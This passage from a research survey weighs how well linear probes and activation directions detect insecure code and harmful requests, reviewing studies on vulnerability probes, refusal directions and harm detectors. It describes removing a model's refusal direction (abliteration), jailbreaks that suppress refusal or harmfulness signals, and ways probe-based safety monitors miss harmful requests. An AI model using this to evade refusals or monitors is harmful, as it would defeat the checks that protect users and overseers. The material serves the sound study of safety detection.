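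The disagreement at the top of the rankings also matters for safety detectors, which can flag only a small share of traffic without blocking many harmless requests. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread for harmful and harmless requests, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 that blocks 1% of harmless requests catches only about 9% of harmful ones. Two detectors with the same AUROC could also flag mostly different requests.

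A probe's success in detecting sarcasm would be weaker evidence about harm than its failure would. Sarcastic speakers usually want at least some listeners to notice, so they often exaggerate or add other cues, whereas an attacker has a reason to remove such cues. But people can be sarcastic about anything, while many harmful requests concern recognisable subjects such as malware. Harm is therefore easier to detect in ordinary datasets, but a probe can score well on them by detecting the subject instead.

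## Whether models represent insecure code as a direction

Researchers usually study this question with pairs of functions taken from security fixes. They label the version before the fix vulnerable and the version after it secure, then test whether a model's activations separate the two. Both versions have the same deployment and possible attackers, so the pairs provide little evidence about context.

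### A direction built from C functions and their fixes

Melo and colleagues tested eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on three sets of paired vulnerable and secure C functions, containing 1,618, 423 and 4,101 pairs. At each layer, they calculated the mean-difference direction between the vulnerable and secure functions in the training data, then projected both functions in each held-out pair onto it.

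In the main experiment, the vulnerable function scored higher than its fixed version in 87–88% of pairs from layer 3 to layer 23, and in 70% at layer 27. Results on the three datasets differed by at most two percentage points, and the averages for different groups of models ranged from 83% to 86%.

The ranking was already this good at layer 3, whereas the privacy direction of Wang and colleagues worked only in deeper layers. A signal that is complete by layer 3 probably depends on single tokens and short phrases, such as the names of the functions the code calls.

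Detecting a vulnerable function on its own was much harder. A logistic probe on activations averaged over all tokens reached an AUROC of at most 0.648. Melo and colleagues conclude that models encode vulnerability mainly as an ordering between two pieces of code. But by the earlier formula for pair ranking, scores that vary widely between functions can produce the same gap between ranking pairs and detecting single functions, even if the activations encode no comparison.

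The low AUROC doesn't seem to come from using a linear probe, because a small neural network with 64 hidden units reached only 0.635–0.644. Larger networks might do better, as might prompts that supply more context. The choice of tokens also changed AUROC by 0.117.

Code length could have produced the signal, because the vulnerable functions in the main dataset were 20% longer on average. When Melo and colleagues removed the part of the activations that length predicts, the probe's peak AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.66 in all eight models. They also recomputed the direction after correcting for length separately in vulnerable and secure code. This check is less convincing because, if each correction was fitted with a constant term, it would have set both class averages to zero and removed the difference that defines the direction. The reported figures show that length doesn't explain the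 AUROC, but not whether it contributes to the 87–88%.

Melo and colleagues also tested whether a probe could distinguish types of weakness, such as SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a database query, and buffer overflow, where a program writes past the memory it reserved. The median AUROC over pairs of types was 0.877, although some similar memory errors were hard to separate. The test used only vulnerable functions, so the probe may have learned to recognize what the code does rather than its flaw. A function that builds database queries looks different from one that copies memory, whether or not either has a flaw. Applying the same probe to the fixed functions would help to check this, because if it sorted them just as well, it would be detecting what the code does.

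Transfer between weakness families is better evidence that they share something. A direction trained on buffer overflows correctly ranked 83.9% of the pairs with information leaks and 80.0% of those with resource leaks, where a program fails to release memory or files. The average over all families was also 83.9%, though injection attacks were lower, at 70–75%. The families cover different subjects, but their fixes may have something in common.

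### Insecure code or edited code

A direction trained on code before and after a security fix might partly capture edits in general, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. To separate security from editing, researchers would need pairs from changes that don't affect security, such as refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Such data are scarce, and the closest dataset that Melo and colleagues cite has 16 C++ examples.

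Cichoń and Dmitruk partly tested this. For each of 67 versions of language models, they trained a logistic probe on 1,000 pairs of vulnerable and fixed C and C++ functions, keeping each project entirely in the training or the test data. The fixed function was longer in 87.5% of the pairs, so calling the shorter function vulnerable beat every probe. They then compared the probes with a classifier based on word counts, separately for different groups of pairs.

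| Pairs | Number | Pair ranking, activation probes | Pair ranking, word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.73 |
| Lengths differ by less than 5% | 564 | 0.72–0.83 | 0.64 |
| Lengths differ by 5–20% | 319 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.85 |
| Lengths differ by more than 20% | 117 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| Fix made the function shorter | 125 | 0.41–0.64 | 0.45 |

The second row shows that the probes use more than length and vocabulary. The last row shows that they mostly learned about code that a fix adds. Many fixes to C code add a check, for example that an index is within an array, and a probe can learn to score functions with such checks as safer. Missing checks cause many vulnerabilities, so this isn't entirely a shortcut. But if a developer fixes a debug endpoint by deleting it, such a probe may well score the vulnerable version as safer.

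The probes' accuracy also varied little between models, even though the models' own verdicts on the same functions differed a lot, so the signal the probes detect probably doesn't require much understanding of security.

A similar problem affects models' answers. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) found that a classifier using only simple code metrics detected vulnerabilities as well as the leading language models of the time. Changing one of these metrics tended to shift the language models' predictions by a corresponding amount.

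### Unseen weaknesses in Python

A direction for insecurity in general should work on types of weakness that its training data didn't contain. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained linear probes on Python functions with four types of weakness. Three let an attacker inject commands into a database query, an operating system or a web page, and the fourth gives access to files outside the intended folder. The test set contained 234 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of other types, 147 of which developers had fixed by changing a single function.

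The probes scored the vulnerable function above its fix in 61–67% of those 147 pairs. Wiryadi also asked each model whether the function was vulnerable and scored it by the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The prompt contained no examples, a few worked examples, or an instruction to reason step by step. These scores ranked 34–58% of the pairs correctly. The table shows the probe's lead over each kind of prompt in percentage points, with asterisks marking statistically significant leads.

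| Model | Probe's pair ranking | Lead over no examples | Lead over worked examples | Lead over step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2% | 17.4* | 16.7* | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2% | 17.2 | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8% | 27.2* | 25.4* | 16.1* |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9% | 18.3* | 21.3* | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4% | 13.1 | 14.1* | 7.2 |

The probe had the higher rate in every comparison, but its lead over step-by-step reasoning was significant in only one model. The written answers were much less useful than the probabilities. They were the same for both versions in 72–97% of pairs and right about both in only 1–13%, depending on the model and prompt.

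These results are evidence of a weak signal that extends beyond the four training types. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 69%, and chance is 50%. Wiryadi doesn't report how well length or word counts would do on the same pairs, and Cichoń and Dmitruk's results show why that comparison matters. The test on unseen types also measures only ranking, and Wiryadi says the main step still needed for deployment is an absolute threshold.

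Absolute detection worked fairly well on new functions with the four types of weakness used in training, with an AUROC of 0.77–0.85, well above the 0.65 that Melo and colleagues found for C. In preliminary runs, Wiryadi's probes for weaknesses that occur mainly in C and C++ performed at chance. It is unclear whether this was due to the language, the type of weakness or the amount of data.

One possible reason is that functions differ in how much of the evidence they contain. When Python code joins a user's text directly into a database query, the flaw is visible in one line, although other code may already have cleaned the text. Risse and colleagues found that whether a C function overflows a buffer often depends on code elsewhere. If this explanation is right, a probe should do better on C when the input also includes the code that calls the function.

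### A security vector and separate probes for each weakness

Two other studies report more favourable results. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) showed a model two code snippets labelled (A) and (B), one secure and one insecure, and asked it to choose. They appended each answer in turn and recorded the activation at the answer. They then subtracted the average activation for the insecure choice from the average for the secure choice to get a security vector. Because they swapped the order of the snippets about half the time, the vector couldn't simply encode the letter.

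In Llama 3.1 8B, secure and insecure choices separated clearly around layer 15, the middle of the model. About 50 pairs were enough to determine the vector. Vectors from Python, C++ and Java pointed in similar directions, with cosines between 0.58 and 0.95 across five models. In the two general-purpose Llama models, the vector had little to do with whether code works, and its cosine with a corresponding vector for correct code was below 0.1. In models trained on code, that cosine reached 0.44.

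The prompt contains both snippets, so the model's activation when it answers can encode which one is safer. In the study by Melo and colleagues, the model received each function separately. A clear separation with paired snippets shows that a model can compare them, but not that it can assess one alone.

Wendlinger and colleagues compared the activation at each token with the security vector for two password functions, one using a secure hash and the other using MD5. The three tokens most aligned with security were in the secure function, and the three least aligned were in the MD5 function. But this is one hand-picked pair, and the model may simply associate MD5 with insecurity. Repeating the test with MD5 in a program that checks files for disk damage would help show whether the model represents insecurity in context or only has this association.

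They also looked for kinds of vulnerability that the model represents separately. They reduced the activations of insecure snippets to two dimensions, then used a linear classifier to sort them into four types, such as memory errors and missing input checks, with an F1 of up to 0.72. Like the type probes of Melo and colleagues, the classifier could be recognising what the code does.

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of nine weakness types instead of looking for one shared direction. The table gives the average accuracy in three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, where chance is 50%. In the first and last rows, the prompt also included labelled examples.

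| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 51% | 49% | 40% |
| Linear probe, code only | 66% | 68% | 75% |
| Linear probe, with examples in the prompt | 69% | 79% | 82% |

A probe on the same code was more accurate when the prompt included examples illustrating the weakness. This is direct evidence that text before the code can make the model's activations on that code more informative about security. However, the examples do not describe where the code runs or who might attack it.

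The accuracies are less certain than they look. All the results for single weakness types are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten test functions per type and a margin of error of roughly eight points on each average. Yu and colleagues also describe a random split but do not say that they kept both members of a pair together. That choice changed AUROC by 0.055 for last-token probes in the study by Melo and colleagues. Accuracy again differed by language, averaging around 90% in the 14-billion-parameter model on the four types that are mostly Python and just over 70% on the five that are mostly C.

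Each of these probes has an easier task than a general detector, because it sees only functions from pairs of its own weakness type. Without knowing the type in advance, one would have to run all nine probes. If each wrongly flagged 10% of secure functions and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag $1 - 0.9^9$, or about 61%, of secure functions. Overlapping errors would lower the combined rate, which Yu and colleagues don't report.

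Probes can also predict flaws before a model writes any code. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) found that tiny changes to a coding prompt, such as replacing one letter, could turn secure output into vulnerable output. They trained probes on the prompt's last token to predict whether the resulting code would pass both functional and security tests. The average AUROC was 0.753 when security depended on checking the input and 0.674 when it depended on one local choice, such as a strong hash function. The labels come from running the code, which avoids the problem with edits. But each probe covered only one combination of model, language and weakness, so the results don't show a shared direction.

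### What successful steering shows about detection

Wendlinger and colleagues tested their vector by adding it to one layer in each of six models while the models wrote code for 91 tasks. The table shows the share of outputs that both worked and passed two automatic security scanners.

| Model | Pushed towards insecure | No push | Pushed towards secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.6% | 33.0% | 34.9% |
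| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6% | 49.7% | 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.1% | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3% | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 42.9% | 42.1% | 48.2% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 42.2% | 45.5% | 46.4% |

The push towards security helped every model, by 1 to 7.5 percentage points. In Llama 3.1 8B, random vectors of the same length gave 49.0%, slightly worse than no push. The vector therefore affects how models write code in a way that an arbitrary vector doesn't.

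To steer the models, Yu and colleagues ran all nine probes at each token and added a correction for each weakness that a probe detected. With the best of four ways to calculate the corrections, the share of secure outputs rose from 76.8% to 85.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model, but by only 1.2 points in the smaller model and 0.7 in the larger one. Applying one type of correction at every token, instead of only when a probe detected a weakness, lowered the share from 84.3% to 81.7% and produced less working code. This is some evidence that the probes identify useful moments to intervene.

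Neither result shows that a direction can detect insecure code. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, however widely the activations vary. Suppose vulnerable functions score 1 point higher than secure ones on average, but scores in each class have a standard deviation of 5. Steering by 1 point then closes the average gap between the classes, but the same direction used as a detector has an AUROC of $\Phi(1/(5\sqrt{2}))$, or about 0.56.

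A steering vector can also work by encouraging caution in general. A programmer who always uses slow, salted hashes will do well on a security benchmark without considering what each hash is for. When Wendlinger and colleagues tripled the strength of their vector and asked Llama 3.1 8B for advice on planning an event, the answer put more emphasis on choosing a safe venue that complies with local rules. This is only one example, but it suggests that the vector isn't only about code.

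Subtracting the direction does not always make code less secure, which is another reason to doubt that it represents security. In the table, subtracting it slightly raised the scores of two models. When Yu and colleagues subtracted all nine corrections in the 7-billion-parameter model, two of the four methods increased the share of secure outputs. The researchers suggest that the corrections may partly cancel when added together.

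Finally, these benchmarks hold the context fixed. The scanners apply the same rules to every program, and each task has a secure solution that the model should always choose. A vector that doesn't depend on context can therefore get a high score.

### Two meanings of "relational"

Melo and colleagues call the vulnerability signal relational because it appears when they compare one version of a function with another. Security is also relational in a different sense, because whether code is secure depends on the threat model, and evidence for one sense isn't evidence for the other.

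Let $s(x, c)$ be a readout's score for code $x$ in context $c$. Ranking a vulnerable function above its fix requires

$$s(x_{\text{old}}, c) > s(x_{\text{new}}, c),$$

where the code changes and the context stays the same. Judging code against a threat model requires

$$s(x, c_{\text{threat}}) > s(x, c_{\text{no threat}}),$$

where the context changes and the code stays the same. A readout that depends only on the code can satisfy the first inequality for every pair, but it gives the same score on both sides of the second.

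Datasets that take their labels from patches test only the first inequality. The threat model still affects these labels, because a project's developers decided that an attacker could exploit the old version, but it never varies for a given function. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* describes a real case where the threat model matters. A file-sharing program checked whether users had permission to share a file, but not whether they had permission to download it. This is a vulnerability only because the program's policy forbids people who can't download a file from sharing it.

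### Holding the code fixed

The direct test would keep the code the same, change the stated threat model and check whether the readout's score changes correctly. Literature searches found no study that does this with activations, though one may exist. Some experiments train models on the same insecure code with and without a stated teaching purpose, but these vary the user's intent without changing what an attacker can do.

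The closest work, *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026), put a threat model in the prompt before each function. AI agents wrote the threat model in advance from the project's code, describing the inputs an attacker controls and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts. The prompt also included warnings from a code scanner, the places that call the function, and other code from its file. A small attention-based probe, which isn't linear, then combined the activations of the function's tokens from four layers into one score.

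On PrimeVul's test pairs, the best single model reached 60.0% accuracy and wrongly flagged 40% of the secure functions. It labelled both functions correctly in 22% of pairs, reversed them in 2%, and gave both the same label in about three quarters. Asking models for a verdict on the same prompt was 7 to 9 points less accurate. Language models can do better on real software as agents that run tools and explore the surrounding code, but this takes many steps.

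The added context made almost no difference. When Lbath and Amini showed one of the models only the function, accuracy fell by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. They expect context to matter more for vulnerabilities that span several functions. The labeling may also explain the result. Both functions in a pair come with essentially the same threat model, and only one is vulnerable, so the threat model alone doesn't predict the label and training would do little to make a probe use it.

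An experiment that keeps the code fixed would need examples whose label depends on the threat model. The hashing and logging programs from earlier could be the first ones.

| Code | Stated context | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Unsalted MD5 | Stores passwords; attacker may steal the hashes | insecure |
| Unsalted MD5 | Checks files for disk damage; no attacker | secure |
| Slow, salted hash | Stores passwords; attacker may steal the hashes | secure |
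| Slow, salted hash | Checks files for disk damage; no attacker | secure |
| Detailed logs | Attacker may read the logs | insecure |
| Detailed logs | Employee may tamper with records | secure |
| No detailed logs | Attacker may read the logs | secure |
| No detailed logs | Employee may tamper with records | insecure |

A probe can classify the hashing rows using a weighted sum of code and context, but it can classify the logging rows only if the model has combined the two. Including both kinds would show whether a probe fails because information is missing or because the model hasn't combined it. The logging rows are also a stricter check, because a probe that ignores the code or the context gets only half of them right, but can still get three of the four hashing rows right.

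The probe has to read a token that comes after the context. All contexts should also have a similar form and length, so that the probe can't learn to associate long or alarming descriptions with insecurity. *Code-Augur* (2026), a system that looks for vulnerabilities, uses a suitable format. Its threat models have separate fields for what the attacker controls, which parts of the program are in scope and where untrusted data enters. An experimenter could change one field at a time. Adding an irrelevant fact of the same length would show how much the score moves when nothing relevant to security has changed, as irrelevant facts did in Schouten and colleagues' experiments on truth.

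The labels need a source other than patches. For some programs, researchers could run a real attack with exactly the powers the context gives an attacker. For others, security experts could independently judge each combination of code and context without seeing the probe's scores. About 200 pieces of code, each in two contexts, would distinguish a ranking rate of 60% from chance.

The test data should contain different weaknesses and threats from the training data. If one probe then ranked the contexts correctly and a single threshold worked across programs, that would be good evidence for a fixed direction tracking insecurity relative to a threat model. If the probe failed but the model answered correctly when asked, the model could work out the label but might not do so at the token the probe reads. If separate probes worked within each kind of threat but didn't transfer, the direction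 would probably change with the context. If the probe and the model's answers were both wrong, the model might not understand the threats well enough for any direction to represent them.

Researchers could run an easier version now by taking a direction trained on patches and scoring the same functions after two different threat models. It would be striking if the scores changed correctly with the threat model, because the direction wasn't trained to do this. If they didn't, a direction trained on varied contexts might still succeed.

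## Whether harmful requests share one direction

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. This direction is the model's mean activation on harmful instructions minus its mean activation on harmless ones, measured at the last token of the prompt. Removing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

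A well-trained model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so the labels "harmful" and "refused" agree on almost all of the data. A refusal direction computed from such data could track harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two, but researchers often treated it as a detector of harm as well.

Most experiments on this question leave out context. They use harmful requests that would be harmful from almost anyone, and harmless requests that are mostly ordinary questions and tasks. They therefore test whether one direction can detect harm that is evident from the text, which is easier than detecting hidden intent.

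### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by using cases where chat models refused harmless requests or complied with harmful ones. Chat software adds a few fixed template tokens after the user's request to mark the end of the user's turn. When Zhao and colleagues deleted these tokens, models refused harmful requests much less often, which suggests that refusal partly forms there. They therefore compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, both of which can depend on the full request.

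At each position, they measured whether the requests the model handled wrongly were closer to the harmful requests it correctly refused or the harmless ones it correctly answered.

| Mistake | Closer group at the request's last token | Closer group at the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a harmful request | refused harmful | answered harmless |
| Refused a harmless request | answered harmless | refused harmful |

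The activations grouped by harmfulness at the request's last token and by the model's behaviour at the prompt's last token. Zhao and colleagues also tested neighbouring tokens, but the request's last token was the only one where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model. They note that the activations in the right-hand column might still represent harmfulness, with the model misclassifying these requests.

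Zhao and colleagues used steering to test whether harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. They defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests, measured at the request's last token. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary refusals couldn't distinguish the two. The researchers then asked models whether a request could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No". Their conference slides give two examples of this test.

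| Request in the question | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (subtracted) | "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes a model refuse an ordinary request but answer "Certainly" here, so the direction doesn't just promote words of refusal. This is good evidence that the model uses something along that direction to judge harm. The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Adding the refusal direction changed the correct answer about the bomb to "No", so it seems to push the model towards that word whatever the question. Such a push would leave the "No" about the cake unchanged even if it also changed the model's judgment.

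Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness measure into a detector called Latent Guard, which flags a request if its activation is closer to the harmful group than to the harmless one. They tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On those that use persuasion, Latent Guard was 75% accurate in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to detect unsafe text. Llorente-Saguer (2026) found in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that Llama Guard 3 did better on plain requests. With a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless requests, Latent Guard caught 57.6% of harmful ones and Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2%.

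Later work supports the view that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *HARC* (2026) found a direction for each in five model families. It also found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction while others suppress the harmfulness direction. A guard that reads only the harmfulness direction would tend to miss jailbreaks that suppress it.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models that had become less likely to refuse after further training on harmless data. A fixed probe kept all of its separation between harmful and harmless requests at the request's last token, but only 38% at the prompt's last token. A newly trained probe recovered 67% of the original separation there, so part of the signal had moved to other directions. On matched safe and unsafe prompts, the fixed probe kept at least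 96% of its separation at the request's last token. These percentages are relative to each model before the further training and don't show how large the original separation was.

Harmfulness scores read from a single token can depend on which token it is. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the token that an instruction ended with explained the scores in 71 of 75 training runs. Every request in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful instructions, ends with a full stop, but almost none of the harmless instructions in the popular Alpaca dataset do. Llorente-Saguer found that this difference alone separates the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99, and removed the punctuation before computing any direction.

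### One direction, several directions or a shared space

A general detector also works only if the model represents harm similarly across subjects as different as weapons and tax fraud. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They trained 55 linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each of 55 narrow categories such as employment scams and racial hate. They then calculated how many directions it takes to describe the 55 weight vectors. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the matrix of weight vectors, in decreasing order, then

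$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

is the share of their total squared length that lies along the best single direction. This share was at least 95% in every layer except the second-to-last. If the vectors have equal lengths, they are typically only about 13 degrees from the shared direction.

The shared direction may not represent harm, however. Shah and colleagues trained each probe to distinguish ten harmful prompts from ten Alpaca prompts. Let $\mu_k$ be the average activation for category $k$, $\bar\mu$ the average over all categories and $\mu_0$ the average for the Alpaca prompts. Then

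$$\mu_k - \mu_0 = (\bar\mu - \mu_0) + (\mu_k - \bar\mu).$$

The first term is the same for all 55 categories and contains everything that distinguishes the harmful dataset from Alpaca, including its style and typical sentence forms. If that term is large, the 55 directions will be almost parallel even if the categories of harm have little in common. The probes were logistic rather than mean-difference directions, but they were also trained to separate harmful data from Alpaca.

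Other results in the study point to such a problem. When the weight vectors were grouped by similarity, the groups matched the broader categories of harm about as well as random groups. When a request counted as harmful if any of the 55 probes flagged it, accuracy averaged only 65% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, and school maths problems. This test should have been easy, since maths problems look nothing like requests for harmful help.

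Other directions worked nearly as well as the ones the probes first learned. After Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations, new probes were still about 87% accurate, compared with 90% before. Both figures may be too high, because the probes classified individual tokens from only 20 prompts each, and tokens from the same prompt could easily have ended up in both the training and the test data.

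Steering with the shared direction reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 94% to 50% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the rate stayed at 100% in Qwen2 7B. Shah and colleagues describe this steering as subtracting harmfulness, whereas Zhao and colleagues made models more cautious by adding it. The two results may not conflict, because the calculation that produces the shared direction doesn't determine which of its ends represents harm.

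An exploratory analysis of Olmo 3 7B, a model with public training checkpoints, found that different categories of harm had related directions throughout training but never shared a single one, even in the finished chat model. The analysis compared mean-difference directions for seven categories at 39 checkpoints, using 1,000 prompts per category. The directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime, and drugs and weapons were close together. Those for hate speech and discrimination were further away, and the one for privacy violations was the furthest.

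Part of this arrangement was present before training, when the model's weights were random. The directions already had an AUROC of about 0.9. The model had not learned anything about harm yet, so this score must come from the words in the prompts. When a language model reworded the test prompts with different vocabulary, AUROC at early checkpoints fell to 0.6–0.8. It then rose during training and was high in the finished model, which is better evidence that the trained model encodes something beyond vocabulary.

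Privacy's distance from the other categories may matter in practice. *NeuroFilter* (2026) tested a general harmfulness probe on prompts designed to make an AI agent reveal private information and found that its accuracy was poor. Probes trained to detect such prompts were close to 100% accurate in all but the first few layers.

### A strong direction that depends on how it is extracted

The best results for a single direction come from Llorente-Saguer, who tested the base, chat and "abliterated" versions of four models, 12 in total, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Abliteration edits a model's weights to remove the refusal direction. For each request, Llorente-Saguer took the largest value of each activation coordinate over all tokens. The training data were 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca.

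The mean-difference direction had an average AUROC of 0.975, and a direction optimised to rank harmful requests above harmless ones reached 0.982. They differed more at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless requests, where the mean-difference direction caught 70.6% of harmful requests and the optimised direction caught 79.7%. AUROC in the abliterated models stayed within 0.003 of that in the chat models, which again suggests that harmfulness doesn't depend on the refusal direction.

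The optimised direction also transferred to other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.961 for HarmBench against Alpaca, and 0.979 for HarmBench against XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words. Surprisingly, XSTest was easier to distinguish from HarmBench than Alpaca was. This may be because most AdvBench and HarmBench requests are commands, whereas most XSTest prompts are short questions. The direction might partly detect commands, or it might partly detect length, since the maximum over many tokens tends to be larger than over a few.

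Llorente-Saguer then changed only how the activations were combined across tokens. In the chat models, the direction found using the maximum over all tokens was about 73 degrees from the one found using the prompt's last token. Removing the last-token direction hardly affected detection based on the maximum. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the direction a probe finds depends on how the activations are combined, and may not be the feature that the model uses.

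The two directions are more similar as detectors than the angle between them suggests. If a direction had an AUROC of 0.99 and activations varied equally in all directions, turning it by 73 degrees would multiply the separation between the classes by $\cos 73°$, or 0.29, and lower the AUROC to about 0.75. But when Llorente-Saguer applied each direction to the other kind of activation, the average AUROCs were 0.94 and 0.98. The refusal direction comes from the same last-token calculation, so its wide angle from another direction doesn't by itself prove that the two track different things. Zhao and colleagues' steering experiment is stronger evidence that they do.

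Further training can also rotate the direction. In three of the four model families, the base and chat models' directions were 17 to 39 degrees apart, and the base model's direction still worked well in the chat model. In Gemma 3, they were 73 degrees apart. The base model's mean-difference direction still had an AUROC of 0.922 in the chat model, but at a 1% false-block rate it caught only 17.5% of harmful requests, compared with 75.1% for the chat model's own direction. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found rotations of up to 35 degrees in four model families, with little loss of AUROC.

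### Probes that fail on unfamiliar requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case that probes for harmful requests don't detect harm. They trained support vector machines on last-token activations from the last layer of seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out examples from the same datasets. They then tested the probes on three new datasets: Dolly, which contains only harmless requests, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful ones. The table gives the range of results across the seven models.

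| Harmful training data | Accuracy on familiar data | Dolly correctly passed | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100% | 79–88% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99% | 89–95% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

A badly placed threshold could explain some of these misses, since Llorente-Saguer's AUROC on HarmBench doesn't depend on a threshold. But in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly requests than of harmful HarmBench ones, so at those thresholds it did worse than flagging requests at random.

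The phrasing of the requests may explain this result. The ForbiddenQuestions prompts are questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of commands. A probe trained on the two could learn to flag questions and would then miss the harmful commands in HarmBench. Llorente-Saguer's direction was easier to transfer because it was trained on one set of harmful commands and tested on another.

Wang and colleagues next trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only the frequencies of words and short phrases. These classifiers were 84–100% accurate on familiar data, and more than 95% accurate for most datasets. As with the vulnerability datasets, this doesn't prove that the probes relied on wording.

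Their experiment with rewritten prompts tests that more directly. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless and kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe trained on the original dataset was only 8–37% accurate on the rewrites. Since the rewrites are harmless, an accuracy of 8% means that the probe wrongly flagged 92% of them as harmful. A caption in the paper describes the accuracy on rewritten prompts as high, which could wrongly suggest that the probes kept working.

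GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites. This table gives the share of these prompts that the probes flagged.

| Model | Source of prompts | Harmless rewrites flagged | Paraphrased rewrites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
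| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The meaning stayed the same between the last two columns, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. The recovery doesn't show that the probes can still detect harm, because all the paraphrases were harmless and a probe that labeled everything with unfamiliar phrasing harmless would do just as well. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would test whether the probes still catch them.

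The test may also be unusually hard for the probes. The HarmBench accuracies are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests that Wang and colleagues tested rewrites of all 200 prompts, including those used in training. If so, a probe that had learned to flag "How to make a bomb" would be tested on a near-copy with the opposite label.

XSTest doesn't have this problem. The probes flagged 40–80% of its harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports a lower but still high rate of 29–42% on a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Its probes did clearly better than a word-based classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but their advantage was much smaller on an independent set.

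### A bad probe or a missing representation

Wang and colleagues' results have two possible explanations. The model may not represent harmfulness in a form that a fixed direction can capture, or it may do so but the probe learned to detect something else from its training data.

A small example shows that the second explanation can produce the whole pattern. Suppose each activation has two numbers. Harmfulness adds (1, 0), and a certain phrasing, such as starting with "How to", adds (0, 3). In the training data, every harmful request has this phrasing and no harmless request does. The mean-difference direction is then (1, 3), and the threshold halfway between the two classes is 5.

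| Request | Activation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, familiar phrasing (training) | (1, 3) | 10 | correctly flagged |
| Harmless, other phrasing (training) | (0, 0) | 0 | correctly passed |
| Harmful, other phrasing | (1, 0) | 1 | missed |
| Harmless rewrite, familiar phrasing | (0, 3) | 9 | wrongly flagged |
| Paraphrased harmless rewrite | (0, 0) | 0 | correctly passed |

The probe classifies familiar data perfectly, but it misses harmful requests from a new source and flags harmless rewrites as harmful. Its accuracy recovers after paraphrasing. However, the direction (1, 0) with a threshold of 0.5 classifies all five correctly.

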